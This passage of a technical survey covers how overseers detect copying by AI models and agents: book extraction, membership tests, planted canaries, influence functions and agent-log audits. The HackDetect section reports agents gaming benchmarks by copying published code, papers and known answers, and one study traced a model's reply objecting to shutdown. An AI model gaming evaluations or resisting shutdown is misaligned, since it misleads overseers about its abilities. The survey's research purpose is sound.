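Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The companies don't publish their training corpora, but reproduced blocks this long are strong evidence that the text was in them. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after training had ended for all four models. None could complete even its opening.

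Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the models. Each figure comes from a single run, and they chose different settings for each model to extract as much text as possible. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, and they recovered more when they started again at each chapter. Its 4.0% therefore partly reflects its refusals. All the results are lower bounds on what the models had memorized.

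The books also weren't typical, since Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose ones that an earlier study had found Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. Yet most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. They tested only 13 books besides the control, partly because a run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cost over $100. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently.

Near-verbatim recall is a poor measure of how serious a case of copying is. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, which is longer than many short stories. Grok 3 recovered only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but the book is so long that this was about 3,700 words. A copied paragraph of 80 words would add nothing to the score. The number of copied words and the length of the longest block are more useful for an accusation of plagiarism.

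The measure also doesn't count retelling. GPT-4.1 scored exactly 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, but its continuation had Ser Waymar face the Others in the snow, as he does in the novel. Ahmed and colleagues noticed borrowed characters, plot elements and themes in the unmatched text from all four models, though they didn't measure how common this was.

### What models reproduce without being asked

Extraction tests show what a model can reproduce when someone tries hard to make it do so. They may say little about how often a user who wants original work will get a copy. Barmina and colleagues built a test called PropMe to compare the two. They used three open models whose training data is public: Comma, DFM Decoder (a version of Comma with further training, mostly on Danish) and OLMo 3 32B. Each model generated text in five settings:

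| Setting | What the model received |
|---|---|
| No prompt | Only the marker that starts a document |
| Minimal cue | One common word, such as "The" |
| Ordinary sentences | Everyday sentences written by volunteers |
| Related sentences | Sentences from unseen sources that resemble the training data |
| Prefix attack | The first 50 tokens of a training document |

The researchers removed any ordinary or related sentence that appeared in full in the training corpus, so that it couldn't work as a prefix. They then searched the full corpus for matches with each of the 200,000 outputs. They tested DFM Decoder against both its English and Danish training data, which made four model-corpus pairs in all.

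To compare a setting with the prefix attack, they define a propensity score:

propensity = f_p / (f_p + f_c)

Here f_p measures copying in the non-adversarial setting and f_c measures it under the prefix attack. The score is 0 if the model copies only under attack, 0.5 if it copies equally in both settings, and 1 if it copies only without the attack. The score is relative, so a model that copies constantly can have the same score as one that hardly ever copies.

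Near-verbatim recall was 4 to 57 times as high under the prefix attack as after ordinary or related sentences, which corresponds to propensity scores of about 0.02 to 0.2. Matches of at least 50 tokens occurred in 0.4–0.9% of outputs after ordinary sentences, 1.4–2.8% after related sentences and 9.0–13.6% under attack. The difference between ordinary and related sentences suggests that a request in a narrow genre may lead to more copying than a general one.

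Without a prompt, OLMo 3 copied considerably more than under attack, with a near-verbatim recall of 0.025 compared with 0.009 and a propensity of 0.74. In two of the other three pairs, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. In the fourth, DFM Decoder scored low against the English corpus because it wrote mostly in Danish. A single English word raised its score to the level of the prefix attack.

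Most of the long matches in unprompted outputs were the kind of boilerplate described earlier, which occurs many times in the corpus. But repetition doesn't explain all of the copying, because 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs reproduced long passages that occur only once in its corpus, compared with 5.1% of its outputs under attack.

In the prefix attack, the models continued the given document with its true next 50 tokens in only 1.0–2.2% of cases, so most of the long matches came from other documents. An overseer who compares the output only with the suspected source would miss these matches.

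These rates can't be applied directly to a chatbot asked for a story. Barmina and colleagues tested base models, which haven't had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. That training could make copying more or less common. They also didn't test prompts that name an author or a title. Asking for a story in the style of a particular writer gives a stronger hint than an ordinary sentence but a weaker one than a prefix, so the rate of copying may fall in between.

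### Membership tests and their false positives

A work can be in the training corpus even if nobody can extract any of it. Membership tests look for a weaker trace, which is that models tend to give higher probabilities to text they trained on, as *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) explains. The simplest test uses the model's *loss* on a document of T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × (log P(token 1) + … + log P(token T))

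A language model assigns each token in a document a probability based on the tokens before it. The loss is low when these probabilities are high, so the test flags any document whose loss is below a threshold as possible training data. The tester sets the threshold using documents that the model never trained on. If 1% of them fall below it, the test has a false-positive rate of 1%.

Loss mostly measures how predictable a text is, so a nursery rhyme written yesterday may have a lower loss than a difficult poem the model has seen ten times. The tester can correct for this by subtracting the loss under a *reference model*, a similar model that didn't train on the document. If both models have a low loss on the document, the difference is small.

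Early results looked better than they were because of how researchers chose their documents. They often took older texts as members and texts from after the training cutoff as non-members. The newer texts mention different people and events, so a test could separate the groups without detecting any effect of training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, report that Das and colleagues demonstrated this with simple classifiers that did not use the model but did better than the best reported membership tests on several published benchmarks.

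Banaei and colleagues avoided the problem by repeating a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training themselves, with new documents inserted. They grouped documents into 7,814 pairs with similar sources, lengths and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The public version of the model was an almost ideal reference model because it had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the inserted documents and the text they replaced.

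The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model was trained on the inserted document once and neither document had appeared earlier in training. On average, training on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2.2%. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner. A single exposure therefore has a measurable effect, but its size varies a lot between documents.

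That variation makes it hard to tell whether a particular document was in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test with the ideal reference detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. Without a reference model, no test detected more than 1.6%, which is barely above the 1% expected from flagging documents at random.

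A flag from the basic test multiplies the odds of membership by 3.8, which is 3.8% divided by 1%. If half of the candidate documents were in the training data, a flagged document has a 79% chance of being one of them. If only one in 500 was, the chance is 0.8%.

With a separate threshold for each type of document, the basic test found 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of full research papers. Repetition made an even bigger difference, raising the detection rate for research papers from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. The rates for repeated papers are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies. A popular story with many copies online is therefore much easier to test for than one that appeared on a single blog.

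Testing a whole collection is much easier than testing a single work. The average effect was 0.71 times the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. Averaging over 13 pairs divides the random variation by √13, or about 3.6, so the effect becomes about 2.6 times the remaining variation. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect an effect of that size about 80% of the time. A newspaper might therefore be able to show that a model was trained on its archive, even if it couldn't show this for any one article.

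But the newspaper would need suitable articles for comparison. In the experiment, the model also assigned higher probabilities to research papers it had never seen, because it had trained on others. This effect was almost twice as large as the effect of training on the paper itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen research papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Testing more papers wouldn't fix this, because the error affects all of them in the same direction.

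The number of pairs needed also depends on the reference model. The ideal reference needed 13 pairs, a version trained on the same data in a different order needed 14, and an earlier public version of the model needed 87. Few people outside a company could train a close reference for its commercial model, because they would need most of the same data.

After the further training that turns this model into an assistant, 89% of the trace's average effect remained. All of these results come from one small model with a billion parameters, and most of the analyses were exploratory additions to Banaei and colleagues' original plan. Larger models may keep stronger traces, as the results for *The Great Gatsby* suggest, but this experiment can't confirm it.

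Repetition and near-copying also blur what counts as exact membership in the training corpus, as *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out. A text that was never in the corpus may overlap heavily with one that was, for example if it quotes a long passage. For an overseer interested in copying, it usually doesn't matter whether the model read an article on the original website or in a slightly edited repost, but it does matter if the shared text came from a third work that both texts quote.

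### Marks planted in advance

Authors can avoid the difficulty of finding comparable texts by adding a random mark to their work before they publish it. The mark is like the fictitious listings in Rural's telephone directory, except that it doesn't have to appear in an output. The author only has to check whether the model gives it an unusually high probability.

Suppose a novelist generates 1,000 nonsense sentences in the same way, picks one at random, and puts it in the online edition of a novel. The other 999 stay private. Later, the novelist calculates how probable a model finds each sentence. If the model never trained on the novel, the published sentence is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The p-value is therefore

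p-value = (1 + number of unused marks that score at least as high) / 1,000

If the published sentence ranks first, the p-value is 0.001. The calculation is the same as in the test with controls, but the novelist doesn't have to argue that the controls are similar enough. The published sentence was picked at random from the same set as the others, so neither its date nor its subject can explain a high rank.

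Such marks have different names depending on their use. A *canary* is a random string, such as a made-up code number, that researchers or developers insert to measure how much a model memorizes. A *copyright trap* is a made-up sequence that an author hides in a work, often many times, to find out whether someone trained on it. A *data watermark* marks a whole collection, for example by adding the same random string to every document or by replacing certain letters with characters that look identical.

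An author can also combine weak evidence from many works. Suppose a blogger prepares two marks for each of 20 essays and tosses a coin to decide which one to publish. A model that never saw the essays should favour the published mark about 10 times. If it does so 16 times, the p-value is about 0.006, even though no single essay would prove anything. Banaei and colleagues used their coin tosses in much the same way, with whole documents in place of marks.

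The main weakness is that a mark may leave too faint a trace to detect. The results for repeated documents suggest that one copy is often too few, so an author would want to repeat the mark. But developers often remove repeated or garbled text before training, which may delete the mark and keep the rest of the work. The model may then have trained on the novel even if the test finds nothing. Marks also can't help with works that went online without one.

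The author has to keep the unused marks private, because a model could be trained on them too if they became public. They also have to decide on the test beforehand, because someone who tries 50 ways of scoring the marks has a good chance of getting a p-value below 0.05 by luck. Finally, the test needs token probabilities, so with a closed model the author may have to ask the company, or a court, for access.

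### From the model to one disputed output

Suppose an agent has written a story whose plot resembles an older one, and the overseer wants to know whether the agent copied it. A membership test or a planted mark can show that the older story was in the training corpus. This proof of access raises the probability of copying before the overseer compares the two stories, but the increase may be small. If the overseer already thought there was a 50% chance that the story was in the corpus, and a 10% chance that the model would draw on it if so, the probability of copying through training was 5%. Proof that the story was in the corpus raises it only to 10%. For a famous story that everyone assumes was in the corpus, the proof adds almost nothing.

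Successful extraction shows that the model stored the older story's wording and wasn't merely trained on it, so the agent could have reproduced it without opening a page. If the disputed output contains 200 words of that story, the match alone makes coincidence implausible, and extraction makes training a plausible source of the copied text. If the output shares only the plot, extraction doesn't show whether the agent used the older text this time. GEMA's case against OpenAI was simpler because the disputed outputs were the lyrics themselves.

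A propensity test measures how often a model copies when given a certain type of prompt. An overseer with no other information about a piece can use this rate as a starting point. If 1% of outputs for similar requests contain long copied passages, that is a reason to run a matching search on every such output, but it doesn't show which ones contain copied passages.

A negative result on these tests doesn't rule out copying. The model may have refused, the prefix may have been a poor choice, or the trace may have been too weak to detect. The agent could also have copied from its prompt or from a page it opened, in which case the model's training would be irrelevant.

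The overseer can test the disputed output more directly by using the original request instead of a prefix. They would calculate the probability of the suspicious passage after that request, both under the model and under a similar one that never trained on the older story. If the passage is far more probable under the first model, its training on the story probably contributed. Near access-freeness is based on the same comparison, applied here to one output, and it is also difficult in practice because somebody has to train the second model.

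## Tracing an output to the training examples that shaped it

An example's *leave-one-out influence* on an output is how much the output's probability would have changed if the developers had left that example out of the training data. To measure this directly, an overseer who suspects no particular source would have to train a new model for every example in the corpus, leaving out a different one each time. *Training-data attribution* tries to estimate the influence of each example without the extra training.

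An overseer with a short list of candidates can remove them one at a time, as Wang and colleagues did with the eight papers in a prompt. A corpus is too big for that. C4, a public collection of English web text, has 365 million passages, so even if each training run took only a day, one run per passage would take a million years. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the results also depend heavily on chance, such as the order in which the model sees the data. One run per passage might therefore not be enough.

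### Estimating the effect without retraining

An *influence function* uses only the finished model to estimate the effect of removing an example from the training data. Statisticians devised the method in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. The derivation below follows *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on training example z when the model's weights are θ, and let J(θ) be the average loss over all N examples. Training finds the weights θ* that make J as small as possible. Now give z a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. At the new minimum, θ_ε, the slope is zero:

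∇J(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

If ε is small, θ_ε is close to θ*, where ∇J is zero. Close to θ*, ∇J(θ_ε) is approximately H(θ_ε − θ*), where H describes how fast the slope changes. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

θ_ε − θ* ≈ −ε × H⁻¹∇L(z)

Each example has a weight of 1/N in the average, so leaving z out means setting ε to −1/N. If M is the loss on the output, then

change in M ≈ (1/N) × ∇M · H⁻¹∇L(z)

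- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the training example's loss. For each weight in the model, it gives the rate at which the loss on z would rise if that weight increased.
- ∇M is the same for the output.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into a movement. The weights move a long way in directions where the average loss is flat, and only a little where it is steep.

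The result is large and positive if changing the weights to fit z also makes the output more probable. For text, M is the negative natural logarithm of the output's probability, so a rise of 0.69 in M means the probability has halved.

A model with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose it predicts y as θx and has four training examples, (1, 2), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 5), with half the squared error as the loss. The best θ is 2. The output in question is the value 7 at x = 3, where the model predicts 6, so M is 0.5. To estimate the influence of (2, 5), we need three numbers:

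- ∇L = −2 × (5 − 4) = −2
- ∇M = −3 × (7 − 6) = −3
- H = the average of x² = 2.5

The estimated rise in M is (1/4) × (−3) × (−2) / 2.5 = 0.6. Retraining without (2, 5) gives a θ of 1.67, a prediction of 5 and an M of 2, so the true rise is 1.5. The estimate is much too low because it assumes a small change to the training data, and removing (2, 5) takes away a quarter of it. The estimate is more accurate if the training set has 100 copies of each example and only one copy is removed.

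| Examples left out | Estimated rise in M | Rise after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 5), from the set of 4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| One copy of (2, 5), from the set of 400 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| All 100 copies of (2, 5), from the set of 400 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Removing one of 100 copies of a training example has little effect, but removing all 100 has about 250 times as much. Adding up the separate estimates for each copy gives 0.6, well short of the true effect of 1.5.

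Neural networks also break the assumptions behind the formula, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and H may have no inverse. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replace H with a related matrix and add a small constant to its diagonal, which guarantees an inverse. But the estimate then describes how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit z slightly better while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they were. That may differ from what would have happened if the model had never seen z.

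This difference could matter for memorized text. Suppose the model above had a second weight that affected only one training example. Training would set this weight to fit the example exactly, so the gradient of the example's loss would be zero, as would its estimated influence. Yet without the example, the weight would have stayed at its initial value. A poem that a model can recite perfectly is similar, so the formula may understate the influence of the texts the model has copied most exactly.

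### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight, so a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10^18 entries. *Kronecker-factored approximate curvature*, or K-FAC, makes the Hessian manageable by ignoring interactions between layers. Within each layer, it replaces the large matrix with a product of two small ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10^12 entries, while the two small matrices have 2 million in total.

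In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used a refined version, EK-FAC, on models with up to 52 billion weights. The previous record was 300 million. They still had to compute a gradient for every training sequence they considered, so they searched only a fraction of the corpus, about 5 million sequences in one scan.

Storing the gradients would avoid computing them again for each new output, but a gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. *Random projection* reduces it to a much shorter list, where each number is a randomly weighted sum of the original ones. The dot product of two short lists is close to that of the two full gradients, so a developer can save the short lists and compare them with the shortened gradient of every later output.

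*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) traces outputs to passages in an entire corpus, C4, which has 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Its method, TrackStar, computes an 8-billion-weight model's gradient for each passage, reduces it to 65,536 numbers and stores them. To trace an output, TrackStar computes the output's gradient and ranks all the passages by how similar their gradients are to it.

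TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same length, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages rank first. Chang and colleagues tested this by searching for passages that support a given fact. Scaling increased the share of facts with a supporting passage in the top ten results from 1.5% to 39.3%. Giving less weight to features that all the queries share, such as the wording of the question, raised it to 51.5%.

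The index took up 87 terabytes, or about 540 bytes per token, compared with seven for infini-gram's exact search. At 540 bytes per token, an index of the 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMoTrace searches would take up about 2,500 terabytes.

More recent work has made these methods easier to use. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that stores gradients on disk and divides the work among several machines. It includes the first open implementations of TrackStar and two other methods, MAGIC and SOURCE. These two follow training step by step, which should bring them closer to true leave-one-out influence, but Sindlinger and colleagues consider them hard to scale to many outputs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reduces computation by using copies of the model that developers kept from different stages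 of training. Barez and colleagues still list memory and computing requirements among the obstacles to using attribution on the largest models.

### How well the estimates predict

The most direct way to check an influence estimate is to retrain the model without the example. In one common test, researchers train many small models on random subsets of the data. They predict each model's output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset, then compare the predictions with the actual outputs. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) calls the result the *linear datamodeling score*. It also reports that attribution works less well when the data contain redundant or distracting text. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies found that influence estimates can poorly predict the effects of filtering or reweighting a language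 model's training data.

Sindlinger and colleagues removed groups of sentences instead of single examples. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They then deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with sentences that mentioned only one half if that half was rare enough, and trained a second model. The first model could recall 261 facts that the second could not, probably because of the deleted sentences, so the influence methods should have ranked those sentences highly.

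For these facts, at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves. In a second corpus, of public-domain and openly licensed text, the best figure was 35%. The methods did better on some points of grammar. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the same construction. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure was 30%, while BM25, the keyword search described earlier, scored 100%.

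Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and trained each only once, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. The task was also easier than the one an overseer would face, because the experiment ranked sentences by how much more they favoured the right answer than a wrong one. An overseer with a suspicious story has no matching "wrong" story to compare it with.

Because retraining was too expensive, Chang and colleagues gave the finished 8-billion-parameter model one extra training step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. This shows the effect of training on the passage again, which may be smaller than its effect when the model was first trained on it.

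### Influential passages that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 and with an embedding search on about 5,400 facts. The table's last column gives the average effect of training the model for one extra step on one of the top ten passages.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
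| Embeddings | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times the effect on the model. Similarly, in a smaller collection where Chang and colleagues already knew which sentences stated each fact, an extra training step on one of those sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for one that TrackStar chose.

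Many of the influential passages were less directly related to the answer. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top result was a short entry for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, it was a biography of a different Alemayehu. Such passages may help the model guess by teaching it which names and countries tend to go together. Some results were noise, such as the page about a comics podcast that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

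Sindlinger and colleagues found the same pattern. With K-FAC, 66% of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia facts mentioned only one half of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling gradients to the same length probably favoured these fragments, because a single name makes up a large share of a short text.

The gap between influence and content narrows as models improve. TrackStar found more passages that stated the fact when the model was larger or had trained longer, but the gap was still wide for the largest model Chang and colleagues tested.

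### Influence without copying, and copying without influence

A training example can strongly influence an output without being its source. Barez and colleagues describe a model asked to translate a paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The influential training text consisted of English sentences about a singer's career, each followed by a Chinese version. It had the right format but did not mention dogs or frisbees. Grosse and colleagues traced a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The reply and the scene share a theme but very little wording, and few readers would call the reply plagiarism.

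Grosse and colleagues found that a typical output draws on many training sequences rather than a handful that the model has memorized, so it usually has no single main source.

Conversely, a model can copy a work even if no single training example had much influence. If 100 websites carry the same poem, removing one copy may change almost nothing, as with the 100 copies of (2, 5). The model still learned the poem from those pages, and the legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann applies too, since being able to copy a work from somewhere else is no defence. To get a meaningful answer, an overseer would have to find the copies with near-duplicate search, then estimate the effect of removing them all. If the agent copied the poem from its prompt or a web page, the poem may have had no influence through training at all.

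A model can still produce an output after all the text that appears to support it is removed from the training data. In the Wikipedia experiment, the first model gave correct answers for roughly 660 of the facts that its corpus supported, and the second still gave correct answers for about 400 of these. The deletion missed some phrasings, and a few answers may have been correct by chance. Other facts may have been easy to infer from related text. If a model can produce a sentence without training on its apparent source, finding that source in the corpus doesn't prove copying.

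The method can also miss a source because of the order of its text. Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence had almost no measured influence if the part related to the output came before the part related to the prompt. Suppose an agent is asked to explain a disease and repeats an essay's theory of what causes it. If the essay gives the cause before it names the disease, the method may miss the essay.

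Influence scores may still help detect ideas that an agent has reworded, because they can connect texts that share almost no words. They are probably most useful when the overseer already suspects a particular story, since there is then no need to search the whole corpus. The overseer could compare that story's influence on the output with that of, say, 200 similar stories from the same corpus. If the suspected story ranked first by a wide margin, that would be some evidence that the agent drew on it. But a story can also rank highly because of its format or its characters' names, so the overseer would also have to compare the plots.

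### A formal condition for giving credit

Livni and Moran, two of the critics who argued that copyright can't be reduced to privacy, later helped write a formal definition of when a source needs credit. *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024) starts from the principle that anyone who doesn't acknowledge an earlier work should be able to produce their own work as if they had never known of it.

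In their definition, a system takes a dataset S and returns some content together with a list of the examples it credits. For every dataset and every example z in it, there are two acceptable possibilities. Either the system always credits z, or its results when it doesn't credit z are nearly the same as if z had been missing. In the second case, every possible result E must satisfy

P(E given S, when z gets no credit) ≤ e^ε × P(E given S without z) + δ

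and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, an uncredited example can make a result at most 10.5% more likely. The comparison resembles Cohen's clean room, but it applies to any influence on the result, including influence on its ideas, whereas the clean room concerns only substantial similarity.

A *support vector machine*, which separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap, meets the condition exactly. Only the points at the edges of the gap determine the boundary. Removing any other point doesn't move it, so the system can credit the edge points and ignore the rest. Livni and colleagues prove that something similar is possible for every yes-or-no classification task that a machine can learn in the standard theoretical sense. The number of credited examples grows only with the logarithm of the size of the dataset.

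However, a list that satisfies the condition might not name the right author. Suppose a poet publishes a poem on her website, a blog reposts it, and a system trained on both pages prints it. The system can satisfy the condition by crediting the blog alone, because removing the poet's page would not change the result. Livni and colleagues also describe a stricter property, under which removing any group of uncredited examples leaves the result unchanged. The list must then include at least one of the two pages, but it can still include only the blog's.

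Another way to satisfy the definition is to limit every example's influence. Cohen notes that a differentially private system never has to credit anything. That seems reasonable if each example contributes very little, but less reasonable if the system has learned an author's idea from a thousand pages that discuss it.

The condition applies to a system's behaviour on every possible dataset, so an overseer can't check it by examining one story. The proofs also concern classifiers, not systems that write text. For now, the definition is more useful for describing what an honest list of sources should achieve than for detecting a missing source.

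### Who can run these methods

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, and ranking the training examples requires the training data. TrackStar also uses statistics that the training software collects during training. For most commercial models, only the developer has all of this. Outsiders can study open models such as OLMo, but the work takes a lot of computing time even on a small scale. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of GPU time, including failed runs, on models much smaller than current chatbots.

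An assistant goes through several stages of training, but Grosse and colleagues analysed models that had completed only the first. Their results can suggest to a developer where a model learned to produce a certain reply, but not why the finished assistant gave that reply rather than another.

Developers could use influence scores to pay authors whose work shaped an output, or to remove training text that led to an unwanted output. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in the scores could lead to unfair payments or unwarranted blame. An author who received no payment would struggle to challenge the decision, because checking the score would require the developer's model weights and training data.

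## Recording what an agent read and did

A log of an agent's task can show directly that the agent copied from a page or file it opened, without any need to estimate the source's influence. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HackDetect, a method for auditing such logs. Two cases in the paper show what evidence a log can provide beyond the finished work.

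One example comes from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which agents repair or extend real software. The agent had to add a feature that lets OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, import records from a book database. OpenLibrary's programmers had already written and published this feature. The agent downloaded the public repository with its full history, searched for the commit (a saved set of changes) that added the feature, and took the finished files from it. Its submission changed exactly those files.

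The other comes from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks. The agent had to find a sorting network for 16 inputs with as few comparators (single comparisons) as possible. The log contains no search for a network. The agent submitted a published network of 60 comparators, which the task's metadata listed as the known optimum, and received full marks.

In the OpenLibrary case, an overseer with only the submissions could probably have found the original by searching public code for matches, and a long identical change is strong evidence of copying. But the overseer couldn't have told whether the agent downloaded the code or had memorized it in training. If the agent had also renamed the variables and rearranged the functions, the search might have missed the original, though the log would still have contained the download.

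It is harder to tell from the output whether the sorting network was copied. Its quality is easy to establish, as in Christiano's toy model, because anyone can run it on all 65,536 sequences of 16 zeros and ones. The match is weak evidence of copying, since there may be few networks this small. But a standard textbook construction gives 63 comparators, and with 120 possible comparators on 16 inputs, there are about 10^125 sequences of 60. An agent that got down to 60 by itself would almost certainly have run a search program, and the log would include it. The absence of a search from the log is therefore evidence of copying, though it doesn't settle whether the agent recalled the network from training or found it in the task's files.

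### What a usable record contains

For each run, Shao and colleagues keep the task description, the agent's messages and commands, the submitted files and the grader's output. They also record the files or web addresses each command accessed and, where available, the time. For each submitted file, they keep a content hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

An overseer who is looking for copying needs much the same process record, with a few additions.

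| What to keep | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The full prompt and a list of permitted resources | Telling forbidden sources from allowed ones |
| Every command and search query | Seeing what the agent was looking for |
| Every file and web address it opened, with the text it received | Comparing that text with the work |
| Timestamps | Checking whether a passage existed before the agent opened the page |
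| Drafts and the final work, with a hash of each | Following how a passage developed, and confirming which version the agent submitted |

Logging the text of a page matters because web pages change. If the log has only the address of an article, the overseer may find a different article there a month later. A hash of the page would reveal the change but couldn't restore the original text. HackDetect's judge has to lower its confidence when the log records only the path of a changed file or cuts off a command's output.

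The record also has to cover every part of the system. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on building other agents. In the paper's own setup, a coordinating agent hands the programming to a second agent. A log of the coordinator alone would leave out any page or file that the second agent opened.

Agents can also lose track of their sources during long tasks. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes web-search agents that may use their tools hundreds of times in one task. When the history grows too long for the model to read, the model summarizes it and continues from the summary. The summary could keep a sentence from a web page but omit the page's address, and the agent might then use the sentence with no way to tell where it came from. The overseer can still trace the sentence if the log contains the original page as well as the summary.

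Logs like these can run to several megabytes, so few people will read one from start to finish. But the pages in a log are also a small collection to search for matches with the agent's output. Suppose an agent opened 40 pages of 2,000 tokens each and wrote 500 tokens. There are then 80,000 × 500, or about 2^25, pairs of starting positions. By the earlier estimate, with 3 bits per token, the expected number of chance matches falls below one at 9 tokens, compared with 17 for a corpus of 6 trillion tokens. A 12-token match would occur by chance in fewer than one such search in a thousand. The overseer can therefore take much shorter matches seriously, as long as they aren't stock phrases.

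### Reachable, used and credited

To link a source or other shortcut to a score, HackDetect checks whether the agent had access to it, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader then gave credit for the result as if the agent had done the intended work.

The audit begins by working out what the task was meant to test, which resources the agent could use and which information it wasn't supposed to have. A filter then picks out parts of the log that deserve a closer look, such as a visit to a private folder, and errs on the side of picking too many. A language model (GPT-5.5 in most of the audits) judges these parts one at a time. It can open other parts of the saved record, but it can't run commands or go online. It has to cite the events, files and lines that support each link, and HackDetect rejects the finding if a cited item doesn't exist.

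An agent can have access to hidden answers without reading them, read them without using them, or use them without getting credit. In one AutoLab task, the agent had to write a fast program for combining two tables. The expected number of matches and a checksum of the correct result were in a folder it could reach, but the agent never opened them and wrote a real program. Shao and colleagues count this as an available shortcut that the agent did not use. They don't count a score as misleading if the agent reads a hidden file but nothing from it affects the submission, or if the agent copies hidden answers but the grader gives no credit for them.

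The middle link is usually the hardest to establish for prose. The OpenLibrary agent took whole files from the published commit, so the commands in the log record the copying almost directly. An agent that writes a story after reading an article leaves no such command. The overseer can compare the two texts and check whether the relevant passage appeared in a draft before the agent opened the article. They can also repeat the task several times without the article. If the story has the same plot twist in nine of ten runs with the article and one of ten without it, the article probably contributed.

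The third link matters less for plagiarism than for testing, since a copied story is still copied if the editor rejects it. HackDetect also does not check whether the agent acknowledged its source, which matters a great deal for plagiarism. An agent that submitted OpenLibrary's code and credited the commit would get the same finding, because the score would still overstate its programming ability. But the copying would be disclosed, and a customer who only wanted the feature might be happy with it. To find undisclosed copying, the overseer has to compare the log with the sources the agent named in its answer.

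### What the audit found

Shao and colleagues applied the method to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The share with a supported finding varied widely, as this selection shows.

| Benchmark | Runs audited | Runs with a finding | How they chose the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 (67.0%) | Runs that passed |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) | One for each task |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 23 (21.7%) | Already suspicious |
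| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 14 (10.8%) | Already suspicious |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 5 (4.5%) | Not selected for suspicion |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0 | Not selected for suspicion |

Only the first row approximates a rate of copying. Frontier Science contains research problems based on published papers, and in most of the runs with a finding, the agent found the paper and copied its solution instead of deriving one. The two models tested had similar rates, 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi-k2.6. These percentages exclude the 466 runs that failed, some of which may have involved copying.

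AutoLab's figure counts tasks in which a shortcut was available, including some in which the agent ignored it. Only four of the 24 tasks involved a published answer, and most of the others had test data within the agent's reach or a flaw in the scoring. The SWE-bench rates can't be applied to those benchmarks as a whole, because Shao and colleagues selected suspicious runs to audit.

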